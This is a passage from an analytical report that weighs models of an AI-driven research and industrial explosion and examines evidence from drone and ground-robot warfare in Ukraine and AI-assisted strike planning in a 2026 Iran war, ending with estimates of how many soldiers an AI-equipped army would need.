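E is the research effort at a given moment, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how well additional researchers add to each other's work, and r is λ/β. The averages across the three fields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. If effort grows in proportion to A, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from the recent rate, at which software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

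This result depends on a doubtful λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers raises their joint output 2.6-fold. In practice, large teams duplicate work and wait for each other, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged at about 1.4, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months instead of 17. With the original values, the same equation also gives infinite progress after 19 months, so it is unreliable far beyond the first few doublings. Economists have tested it on inputs that grow by a few percent a year, not by factors of ten.

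Other problems with the data could bias estimates of r in either direction. AI companies were buying far more chips while their software improved, so some of the apparent software progress may have come from the chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r would then be lower than estimates from past data. Estimates could also be too low, because most ignore improvements made after the first stage of training. They also treat better AI as equivalent to more AI, although a thousand mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has.

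### Scarce computing power for experiments

The simple model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If the workforce grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power. In a simple correction by Ho and Whitfill, r falls to a third of its original value if computing power makes up two thirds of research effort and stays fixed. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then become 0.4 to 0.63, and the loop fades roughly as in the first row of the table.

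Even that correction lets additional labour partly make up for missing chips. How much depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose labour and computing power start with equal weight, and labour alone then grows a millionfold. If σ is 1, research effort rises 1,000-fold. If σ is 0.5, it can never more than double. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If they did, even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion.

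Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper and companies use more than ten times as much per employee, they are replacing labour with chips and σ is above 1. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make a software explosion plausible.

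Their alternative model counts experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper, and companies paid for the experiments anyway. Under this model, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. More efficient software does not help, because it cuts the cost of the experiments and of the training runs they have to match by the same factor.

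The data are too weak to decide between the two models. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of possible large experiments in the alternative model, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

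Researchers can also learn a lot from small experiments. They have long predicted the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and better predictions would let them run many more useful tests on the same chips. Companies have added chips faster than staff, so they may have too few researchers to use their chips well. If so, more labour would help a good deal before computing power became the limit. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, which would be more informative than further statistical studies of past data.

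Training also takes time, and Chan and colleagues note that a large run can last three months or more. If doublings start at 4.5 months and shrink by 24% each time, the third would take only 2.6 months, less than one such run. To keep that pace, developers would have to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, and nobody knows how much improvement that allows. The supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace. In mathematics and programming, AI can generate its own practice material and check the answers, but in biology the checking is slow and expensive.

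None of these limits is certain to stop the loop. In a paper discussed by METR (2026), two METR researchers and seven other economists reviewed the possible bottlenecks and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but described their own numerical estimates as very loose. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that AI research by AI would keep accelerating without more hardware. AI researchers have been more sceptical in surveys, giving a median 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Lifland and colleagues report that, if the loop does take hold, Tom Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in around a year.

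### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technological progress in general would speed up greatly even without a software explosion. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the amount of research AI could do grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year AI systems become about ten times more efficient to run and the chips available to run them increase 2.5-fold. While AI does little of the world's research, this growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does as much research as people, the total would grow at close to the AI's rate.

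They then ask how much research effort would produce a hundred years of technological progress in ten. Ten times the effort would be far too little, because ideas get harder to find and researchers get in each other's way. Their equation requires an increase of about 600-fold over the decade, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment. In their conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing and the software loop fails, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about 10-million-fold in a decade, which is 1,000 times the higher requirement.

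Such a large margin would make most objections irrelevant, but it depends on the form of the equation. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse report an alternative from the economist Phil Trammell. AI researchers would first do the work that can be done in parallel, and more and more of the remaining work would have to be done in sequence. If the pace of progress therefore rises only with the logarithm of effort, ten million times the effort produces technological growth of 19.6% a year. A century of progress in a decade requires about 15%, so the thousandfold margin almost disappears, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear on this assumption, though they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

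They have several replies to the objection that experiments are slow. Progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could raise the average rate of progress even if medicine did not advance. Researchers with almost unlimited thinking time could plan each experiment far better and reanalyse old data. And if experiments were the main constraint, companies would pay for more laboratories and staff them with more people, and later with robots. The last two replies apply to weapons research, but the first does not, because progress in mathematics cannot make up for a missile that still has to be flight-tested.

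One illustration compresses the century after 1925 into ten years. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. This example has factories and test sites speeding up along with the physicists, which is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

### How fast robots and factories could multiply

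AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that robots would closely follow AGI, because an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, and they expect better AI to fix much of this. Good software would remove one obstacle, but someone would still have to build the robots.

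*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how quickly factories could increase robot production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that demand jumps at the end of 2027 and money is no constraint, but people still run the factories. The table gives the estimates of yearly production.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable by the end of 2030 | Plausible if things go well |
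|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drone | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The fast doubling for humanoids is probably temporary, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want them for research or publicity. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a strong, slow movement at a joint. If humanoid makers bought the entire current output of the scarcest types, they could build about 500,000 robots a year. A new factory can be ready in six to nine months in China if everything goes well, but takes two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant can take six to ten months. Drone production can grow sooner because small workshops can assemble drones.

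These estimates leave out robots that build robots. Tom Davidson has studied that loop with Rose Hadshar, a colleague at the research organisation Forethought. In a podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases of an industrial explosion. AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without them, and finally factories assemble materials atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-sustaining growth is stronger in industry than in software. MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper gives one reason: an industrial loop can expand everything it needs, whereas a software loop has a fixed number of chips. Doubling the factories doubles output, and any gain in efficiency adds to that.

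MacAskill and Moorhouse offer two rough estimates of how fast automated production could grow. In the first, automated factories take two years to copy themselves and devote three quarters of their capacity to doing so, so their number grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years. In the second, a robot costs $100,000 and works five times as many hours as an employee who earns $50,000 a year. Each year it does $250,000 worth of work and costs $25,000 to run, so it pays for itself in less than six months. If the owners reinvested everything, the number of robots could double about twice a year.

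A thousandfold increase takes about 25 years at the slower of these estimated rates and five at the faster one. The payback calculation assumes that a robot can do the whole job and that the price of its work stays the same, but competition would lower that price once robots are common. The calculation estimates how quickly investors would want more robots, while the supply of gears and factories would determine how quickly they got them.

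Davidson and MacAskill also discuss doubling times as short as a week. The biological argument for such speeds is that fruit flies, which have brains, senses and limbs, can double their total mass in less than a week, which shows that physics permits complicated machines to reproduce very fast. But a fly grows from food that other organisms have already made. Building a robot requires mines, refineries and chip plants, and nobody has designed a robot that can be built without them.

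### Energy and materials

A shortage of energy would not stop an industrial explosion early. People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing the light on 2% of the oceans would provide 100 times the energy the world uses today. With present designs, the solar plants would need 20 billion tons of copper, but known and expected undiscovered deposits hold about 6.6 billion tons.

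By these figures, the accessible copper would allow roughly a 33-fold expansion, or five doublings, but only if none were used for anything else. The Earth's crust contains thousands of times more than the 20 billion tons, but in concentrations too low to mine profitably today. Engineers could also replace some of the copper with other metals. Limited materials are therefore a weak argument against the first few doublings and a stronger one against later ones, which would require new mining methods as well as more robots.

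Even five doublings would matter a great deal to an army, because they would raise production from 16 million drones a year to 512 million. Permits, power lines and mines could still delay the early doublings, since a country can have enough copper and still need years to open a mine. A government that overrode local objections would move faster, but that doesn't settle whether it could gain a decisive economic advantage.

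### From faster design to weapons in the field

Weapons development has long bottlenecks of the kind that the economist Benjamin Jones models in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. After engineers design a system, the armed forces must test it, fund it, sign contracts, wait for the first deliveries and train its users. The next table uses invented numbers to show how making research and design ten times faster would affect three kinds of project if nothing else changed.

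| Stage, in months | New missile | Cheap drone | New software for existing drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and design | 48 | 6 | 6 |
| Testing | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| Budgets and contracts | 24 | 3 | 0.5 |
| First production | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Training | 12 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total today | 144 | 16 | 8 |
| Total with design ten times faster | 101 | 10.6 | 2.6 |
| Overall speed-up | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 3.1 times |

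The missile arrives three and a half years sooner but still takes more than eight years, because the stages other than design take eight years. A programme that began in January 2028 with the faster design tools would deliver in 2036 instead of 2040. The drone software gains far more because an army can install it without building anything.

Better design could also shorten the other stages. Suppose the missile's 36 months of testing consist of three equal rounds of flights, each followed by corrections. If better simulations remove two of those rounds, the total falls from 101 to 77 months. That 24-month saving is more than half of what the tenfold gain in design saved. Simulations work best where engineers already have good data, so an improved version of a familiar missile would benefit more than a weapon based on new physics. The military may also insist on the full number of flights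 until it trusts the simulations.

Budgets and approvals follow fixed calendars even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. In wartime, governments can shorten these steps by decree. Soldiers still need time to learn a new system, although an autonomous system may need fewer soldiers.

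Producing enough weapons to matter in a war takes longer than delivering the first few. Denain and Rivière find that the United States and the European Union together increased artillery shell production about 1.7-fold a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, having barely increased it before. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes more than four years. American fighter production in the Second World War grew 2.8-fold a year, fast enough for a tenfold rise in a little over two years, but the government had turned much of the economy over to the war. If robots were already building factories, production could grow faster, so the industrial loop would eventually increase the supply of missiles more than faster design would.

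Faster research also makes weapons go out of date sooner. The missile in the table spends eight years in testing, contracts, production and training after its design is finished. If research runs ten times faster throughout that period, the design will be as outdated when the first unit receives it as an 80-year-old design would be at today's pace of research. Armies would then have good reason to buy simple airframes and vehicles in bulk and keep replacing their software, rather than commit to complicated hardware that they cannot change later.

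## What recent wars show about machines replacing soldiers

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of cheap machines that armies buy in bulk and modify every few weeks. Drones now cause most of the casualties, and ground robots carry a growing share of the supplies near the front. But soldiers still occupy the ground, almost every machine needs a trained operator, and Ukraine is still short of infantry. In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used AI for the staff work behind air strikes.

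### Casualties caused by drones

Drones caused less than 10% of casualties in Ukraine in 2022 and about 80% in 2025, according to a French Institute of International Relations estimate quoted by Euromaidan Press (2026). Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence agency, puts their share of deaths and injuries at 70 to 80%, according to the Hungarian news report *Ukrajnai háború* (hirado.hu, 2026). *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* (Molloy, 2026), a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, also gives about 80%. These estimates may not be independent, because outsiders rely heavily on Ukrainian data.

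Ukraine's own figures vary more. It counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or too badly wounded to return in September 2026, and attributed 32,739 of them, or about 70%, to drones (Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026)). Dagens' *Even Russia now seems to acknowledge* (2026) gives a share of 96% for March. Drones hit nearly the same number of soldiers in both months, but the implied total for March is lower, at about 35,400 casualties. Other weapons may have caused more casualties in September, when Ukraine was attacking near the town of Lyman, or the March total may have included only casualties confirmed on video.

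The share of casualties a weapon causes doesn't show how many soldiers an army needs to use it. A claim by Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, is more relevant to manpower. He told The Economist that his units are 2% of the armed forces but cause more than a third of Russian losses, according to Dagens' *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed* (2026). That would make his soldiers about 17 times as deadly as the average. But they depend on infantry whose positions the Russians have to attack, and on many other people who supply them and find targets. And around half of all drone casualties must come from crews in ordinary brigades, outside his command.

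Drones have caused heavy losses among attacking troops. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026) that Russia lost nearly eight soldiers for every one Ukraine lost in the first half of 2026, up from two or three for much of the war. It attributes this largely to drones. Russian troops advanced only 50 to 90 metres a day in the main sectors, and in April and May they lost more ground than they took.

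This weakens an earlier objection. In 2025, *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argued that Ukraine was still slowly losing ground despite being a world leader in drones. But drones can help stop an attacker without reducing the need for soldiers. The Latvian report concludes that drones make a strategic breakthrough less likely for either side, and if that prolongs the war, both armies will have to keep recruiting.

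### Supply runs by ground robot

Near the front, Russian drones have made ordinary trucks and ambulances too vulnerable to use. Ukraine now sends remotely controlled ground robots instead, and almost every brigade has a unit that operates them, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The table combines three monthly counts from Ukraine's defence ministry, all of them one side's claims, published in 24 Kanal's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026), Censor.NET's *302,000 Russian troops have been killed or wounded by Defense Forces drones* (2026) and Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026).

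| Month in 2026 | Ukrainian ground-robot missions | Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones | Russian ground robots hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 29,572 | 460 |
| February | 7,960 | 26,204 | 293 |
| March | 9,072 | 33,989 | 215 |
| April | 11,028 | 33,961 | 223 |
| May | 14,059 | 30,548 | 323 |
| June | 16,663 | 27,072 | 370 |
| July | 19,935 | 30,272 | 456 |
| August | 25,136 | 29,554 | 511 |
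| September | 28,491 | 32,739 | 498 |
| October | 31,398 | 27,829 (to 25 October) | 466 |

Ground-robot missions doubled about every four and a half months, while the number of soldiers hit by drones stayed about the same. Most of the robots' missions are simple deliveries, though they also evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, scout, launch drones and attack. Automation in 2026 therefore grew fastest in support work.

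Part of the growth may come from better record-keeping. Units earn points for each confirmed hit or completed mission and spend them on new equipment, so they have a strong reason to log everything. But the ministry's purchases suggest that the growth is real. It had contracted for more than 22,000 ground robots by about the middle of 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026).

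A robot typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms, which would take a soldier with a 25-kilogram load about ten trips under threat from drones. Dagens' *Robots take the lead in Ukraine's latest battlefield move* (2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's claim that each of the first 22,000 missions of the year saved a life. That must be an exaggeration, because most supply trips on foot would not have killed anyone, and commanders would not have ordered some of them.

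The robots' lifespan is harder to establish. The 66,300 missions in the first half of the year amount to only about three for every robot contracted in that time. This isn't a loss rate, because manufacturers had probably not delivered all of these robots and units log only successful missions, but it gives no sign that a typical robot survives dozens of trips. Ukraine also claims to have hit 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November, but calculating a loss rate would require knowing how many Russia used. The ministry argues that each loss forces Russia to send more armoured vehicles or people instead.

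### Attacks without infantry

In April 2026 Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that the troops holding it had surrendered. He called it the first such assault of the war. Officials did not say where it happened, and Newsmax's *Zelenskyy* (2026) notes that nobody could independently verify the claim. In May, Ukraine's 100th Mechanised Brigade carried out a smaller attack with three robots, one of which distracted the defenders while another brought 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter, according to 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*.

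The largest known attempt took place near Lyman on 28 October. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) describes footage of 28 Ukrainian ground robots, which Russian channels were the first to circulate. Eighteen reportedly carried two anti-tank grenade launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate in Russian positions. The Russians claim they detected the robots and stopped them with drones, and pro-Russian sources say all 28 were destroyed. By 6 November the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack, and it was unclear whether infantry took part.

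This attack may not have saved much labour either. A ground robot's operator sees the terrain through a low camera, while a drone overhead provides a wider view. If each of the 28 robots had its own operator, the attack needed about as many people as an infantry platoon, plus the drone pilots. The robots did spare these people from having to cross open ground.

Robots have been more useful alongside infantry. In Operation Vivaldi, also near Lyman, Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps claims to have retaken 277 square kilometres by mid-October. Sega's *Украйна за първи път проведе мащабна операция с бойни роботи* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, describes the method. Ukrainian crews first block Russian reconnaissance drones and strike infantry positions to make the Russian soldiers take cover. At night, large drones then drop robots loaded with explosives, sometimes more than 10 kilometres behind the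 front, and the robots drive to their targets. Ukrainian soldiers advance on foot, dig in, and wait while artillery, drones and more robots attack the next stretch. Other robots clear mines ahead of the assault troops.

Soldiers and machines divided the work similarly at the village of Novoplatonivka. An armed robot gave covering fire while Ukrainian soldiers searched the village and drove out the remaining Russians (Jauns.lv's *Kājnieku vietā kaujā dodas roboti* (2026)). In April the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concluded that robots were not replacing infantry, because Ukraine still needed soldiers to clear trenches and hold ground.

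Defence may be easier to automate than attack. Robot Today's *FUTURE WARFARE*, an article on a trade website, reports that a single ground robot held a frontline position for 45 days. A defending robot can stay under cover and shoot at whatever approaches, while an attacking one must cross rough ground where hills and vegetation block its radio signal. Drones can also lay mines on the routes enemy infantry would use. Machines can make ground much harder for the enemy to take, although Molloy repeats the army cliché that a drone cannot hold it.

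### The people behind the machines

By February 2026 many Ukrainian frontline units had only 50 to 60% of their authorised soldiers, and some had as few as 30%. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in some sectors at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. About 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, and analysts put the overall shortage at 300,000. Ukraine increased its drone production from about 5,000 in 2022 to 4.5 million in 2025, but this was not enough to replace the missing soldiers.

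The thin front line is the best evidence that machines do replace infantry, because without drones Ukraine could hardly hold it with so few soldiers. But the line is thin because Ukraine lacks soldiers, and commanders might well put more infantry there if they had them. A defence that relies on drones can also fail in bad weather. In November 2025, fog grounded much of the aerial reconnaissance around the city of Pokrovsk for several days, and Russia attacked with a column of vehicles that drones would normally have destroyed.

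The machines also require new kinds of labour. Before 2022 Ukraine's army had no formal specialisation for drone operators. It now has several, along with drone companies inside its brigades and a separate branch for uncrewed systems. One participant told Molloy that an interceptor drone needs a radar crew to guide it and another crew to fly it. On other missions, the commander and the operator work apart from each other and from their antennas, because radio signals reveal where the antennas are.

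Training these crews takes months. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026), a study based on interviews in Ukraine, describes 51 days of basic training followed by five weeks at a drone centre. The 1st Azov Corps adds three or four weeks, for a total of about 16. Countermeasures can make a new drone vulnerable within six months, so instructors spend two or three days a month practising with experienced operators. Three Ukrainian charities alone have trained more than 250,000 people in drone skills since 2022.

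Matlack and Gill often heard an estimate that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. Many of the people who gave it train pilots or sell training, so they have an interest in a high figure. But the US Air Force has also struggled to find crews for its much larger uncrewed aircraft. In *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, GAO, the US Congress's spending watchdog, recommended that the Air Force track whether it was recruiting and keeping enough pilots and sensor operators.

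Existing soldiers can fill some of the new posts. Tanks have become rare at the front because drones spot and destroy them easily, though armies still use them in cities and bad weather. In The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian tank commander says his crew would be willing to retrain to become more effective.

Machines can reduce an army's need for recruits even if every soldier they replace becomes an operator or mechanic, because armies recruit partly to replace losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army loses 5% of a 1,000-person infantry force each month. It needs 600 replacements a year to keep the force at full strength. If it moves the same 1,000 people to drone posts farther back and loses 1% of them each month, it needs only 120.

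That saving shrinks as the enemy gets better at targeting operators. Justin Bronk, a RUSI researcher, told Forces News that more Ukrainian drone operators died in the summer of 2025 because Russia was targeting their hiding places. Molloy calls the drone operator the most valuable asset on the battlefield and the enemy's first target. Ukraine is now trying to move the operators of some interceptor drones out of reach, though each drone would still need someone to fly it. In March 2026 its forces first confirmed shooting down Russian attack drones with remotely operated interceptors, and a month later the defence minister said their pilots could work from hundreds or even thousands of kilometres away.

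Russia's experience also suggests that drones don't simply replace soldiers. Russia uses drones on a huge scale but, by Ukraine's count, had to replace more than 46,000 lost soldiers in September alone. Matlack and Gill report that it also aims to train 1.5 million drone operators by 2030.

### What the machines do by themselves

Software in Ukrainian drones handles parts of an attack, while people make most of the decisions. Functions now in use include target recognition, navigation and steering on the final approach, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield. Even in a robot assault near Kharkiv in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and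 ground robots* (2026).

| Task | What software can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the area | Follow a route, or match camera images to stored satellite pictures when GPS fails | Plan the route and fly most short-range drones |
| Finding a target | Recognise vehicles and infantry, usually from about 1 km | Decide whether to attack |
| Final approach | Track the chosen target for several hundred metres without a radio link | Pick the target and start the tracking |
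| After the mission | Very little | Reload, recharge and repair |

Terminal guidance, in which software steers a drone through its final approach, probably saves the most labour, because it needs neither a steady radio link nor a highly skilled pilot. CSIS found that it raises the share of small attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, and one company sells it in a module for $50 to $100. At the midpoints of those hit rates, a crew needs 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7. The same number of pilots could therefore hit about five times as many targets, if someone found the targets and the crews didn't spend most of their time on other work.

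In 2024, Ukraine's army bought 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of that year's production. Scharre, a military technology expert at CNAS, writes that many Ukrainian drones can now find their way to the target if jamming cuts the link to the pilot (Scharre, 2026). He adds that most drones still have a remote pilot or use simple automation, such as returning to base when they lose contact.

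Both armies have also beaten jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a thin fibre-optic cable. Molloy reports that such drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026 and have since reached 40 or more. The pilot can fly the drone into a basement and still see the target clearly, but each pilot controls only one drone, so the cable saves no labour. As long as cables work this well, armies have less reason to hurry towards autonomy.

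Scharre forecasts swarms of hundreds or thousands of drones that coordinate among themselves while one commander directs them all. The number of drones would then no longer depend on the number of pilots, but Ukrainian manufacturers are still working on interceptors that can fly a whole mission unaided.

### Planning air strikes in the Iran war

The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war with Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (mid-April 2026). The war had begun at the end of February, so the average was at least 280 targets a day. AI helped combine intelligence reports, decide which targets to strike first, and assemble strike packages (the aircraft, weapons and support for an attack).

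US headquarters did much of this work on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that shows intelligence from many sources on one screen. It now includes large language models, and Scharre thinks the Iran war was probably the first in which any military made significant use of them. He writes that they were particularly useful because commanders often redirected aircraft in flight to new targets and planners had to adapt quickly.

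AI did these tasks in place of analysts and planning officers, but that doesn't mean the headquarters needed fewer people. If AI halves the time needed to prepare a strike, commanders can release half their planners or prepare twice as many strikes. In a war with thousands of targets, they have an obvious reason to prepare more strikes. Staff must also check the AI's output, because a mistake in a target list can kill civilians. Foreign Policy warns that language models fail in unfamiliar ways and are vulnerable to manipulation.

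In Ukraine, software called Griselda processes intercepted Russian messages, and its founder says it does 99% of the transcription and interpretation that people would otherwise do. He is selling the product, but the claim is plausible for routine transcription. In practice, an army would probably use such software to read far more messages than its analysts could.

Faster planning did not relieve the shortage of missiles. Scharre reports that by June the United States had used about half of its Patriot interceptors and 50 to 80% of its THAAD interceptors, which are designed to stop ballistic missiles. A Patriot costs about $4 million, while the Iranian drones it sometimes shot down cost $35,000 or less. Software can recommend which threat to engage first, but replacing the missiles will take years.

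The Pentagon has given three million military and civilian staff access to language models, and over a million have used them. This shows wide interest, but the total doesn't distinguish an officer who used a model once to edit an email from one who plans every operation with it.

### Drone purchases and personnel decisions

The United States has found it harder to buy cheap drones than to give staff access to AI. The Defense Department's Replicator programme, launched in 2023 to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems quickly, produced only hundreds, according to Scharre. He blames an industry used to building expensive weapons in small numbers, and the high price of avoiding Chinese technology.

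The Pentagon has since committed over $1 billion to acquire 340,000 drones by 2027, or about $3,000 each. The US Army wants at least a million by 2028, although it was recently buying only 50,000. Ukraine's forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. At that rate, a million would last less than five months.

Such an army would also need many trained crews. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that the Pentagon must change its personnel, training and organisation along with its equipment. It also argues that large numbers of cheap machines could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with a bigger army. This is an argument for getting more military power from the available soldiers, which doesn't require reducing their number.

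China is in a much stronger position to produce drones at scale. The Chinese company DJI dominates the market for hobby drones, from which today's small military drones developed. Molloy finds that Ukraine still depends almost entirely on China for magnets, motors and processors, and a manufacturer told her that Ukraine and Russia both bought their fibre-optic cable there. Making most of the world's parts would let China expand production quickly in a war and withhold parts from an opponent, though it doesn't mean China already has a large military drone force.

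The personnel decisions in Ukraine and Russia that Molloy and Matlack and Gill describe add people for drone work. Ukraine created new military occupations and a new branch of its armed forces, and Russia set its target of 1.5 million operators. If automation were already replacing soldiers outright, governments would be authorising fewer troops and citing machines as the reason. Neither country is a good guide to what a government would do in peacetime, because an army fighting for territory will take all the soldiers and machines it can get. A peacetime government that wanted to save money might cut posts sooner.

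### Selective reporting and more capable AI

Most of what outsiders know about robot attacks comes from the armies involved. Ukraine publicised the surrender in April without saying where it happened, and Russia supplied the footage of the October attack that it claims to have defeated. Each side has a reason to keep quiet about its own failures, so outsiders cannot calculate how often such attacks succeed. During Operation Vivaldi, Ukrainian bloggers and analysts also delayed reports of captured ground at the General Staff's request.

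Casualty figures have similar problems. Russia has published no official totals since the early months of the war. In March 2026 Zelenskyy said, citing intelligence assessments, that 62% of Russian losses were deaths, which the Kyiv Independent could not verify (*Why more Russians are reportedly dying in Ukraine than ever before*, 2026). Wars have traditionally produced three to five wounded soldiers for every death. If Ukraine's figure is right, drones have lowered the share of casualties who survive as well as changed how many soldiers are hit, and an army would have to permanently replace more of its casualties.

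None of the machines in these wars used AGI. The modules on Ukrainian drones recognise images and follow objects, and the language models in the Iran campaign assisted human planners. More capable AI could do much of the flying that now takes months to teach, but the need for mechanics, loaders and infantry would fall much less unless robots also became better at physical work.

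## Estimates of how many soldiers an AI-equipped force would need

How many soldiers an army could replace with AI depends first on what its soldiers do. Only about a quarter of the US Army's enlisted members have combat jobs, so AI could take over much of the army's work without replacing any infantry. Official data show how many people hold each kind of job but not how much of that job AI could do, so any estimate of the total number of soldiers replaced depends on assumptions about that share.

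### What soldiers do

The US military had 1,267,738 active-duty members in 2024, of whom 81.6% were enlisted and 18.4% were officers, according to the Department of Defense's *2024 Demographics Profile*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that they work in almost every civilian occupation, as well as in purely military ones. CNA's *Table B-20. Active Component Enlisted Members, FY19* breaks down the Army's 387,075 enlisted soldiers in 2019 by occupation. The last column of the table below sorts each area by its main kind of work.

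| Occupational area | Enlisted soldiers | Share | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry, gun crews and seamanship | 101,071 | 26.1% | Combat |
| Administration | 55,596 | 14.4% | Desk work |
| Communications and intelligence | 49,786 | 12.9% | Desk work |
| Other technical | 11,607 | 3.0% | Desk work |
| Electrical and mechanical repair | 53,632 | 13.9% | Physical support |
| Supply and services | 46,909 | 12.1% | Physical support |
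| Medical | 33,523 | 8.7% | Physical support |
| Electronics repair | 21,334 | 5.5% | Physical support |
| Crafts | 9,691 | 2.5% | Physical support |
| No occupation, such as trainees | 3,926 | 1.0% | None |

This puts 30% of enlisted soldiers in desk work, 43% in physical support and 26% in combat. The sorting is crude, because a communications specialist may also put up antennas and an infantry sergeant may also write reports. The figures leave out civilian employees, contractors and officers. If officers make up 18.4% of the Army, as they do of the whole military, and all of them do desk work or command, those two categories together account for 43% and combat falls to 21%. The true combat share is somewhat higher, since some officers lead platoons or fly helicopters.

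### Decisions that people must make

Some work stays with people because a law or policy requires it. The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most such weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. But the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez in October 2025 that senior officers often speak of keeping humans "in the loop", although this is not official policy.

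How a military interprets "appropriate" greatly affects how many people it needs. Suppose that 10,000 drones each find one target an hour and that a person needs two minutes to judge each target. Approving every attack individually would take 333 people at a time, or about 1,000 over three shifts. If one decision covered 50 drones attacking the same column of vehicles, seven people at a time would be enough. Flying every drone by hand would take 10,000 pilots per shift, so a force whose drones could do everything else would need far fewer people even if a person had to approve each attack.

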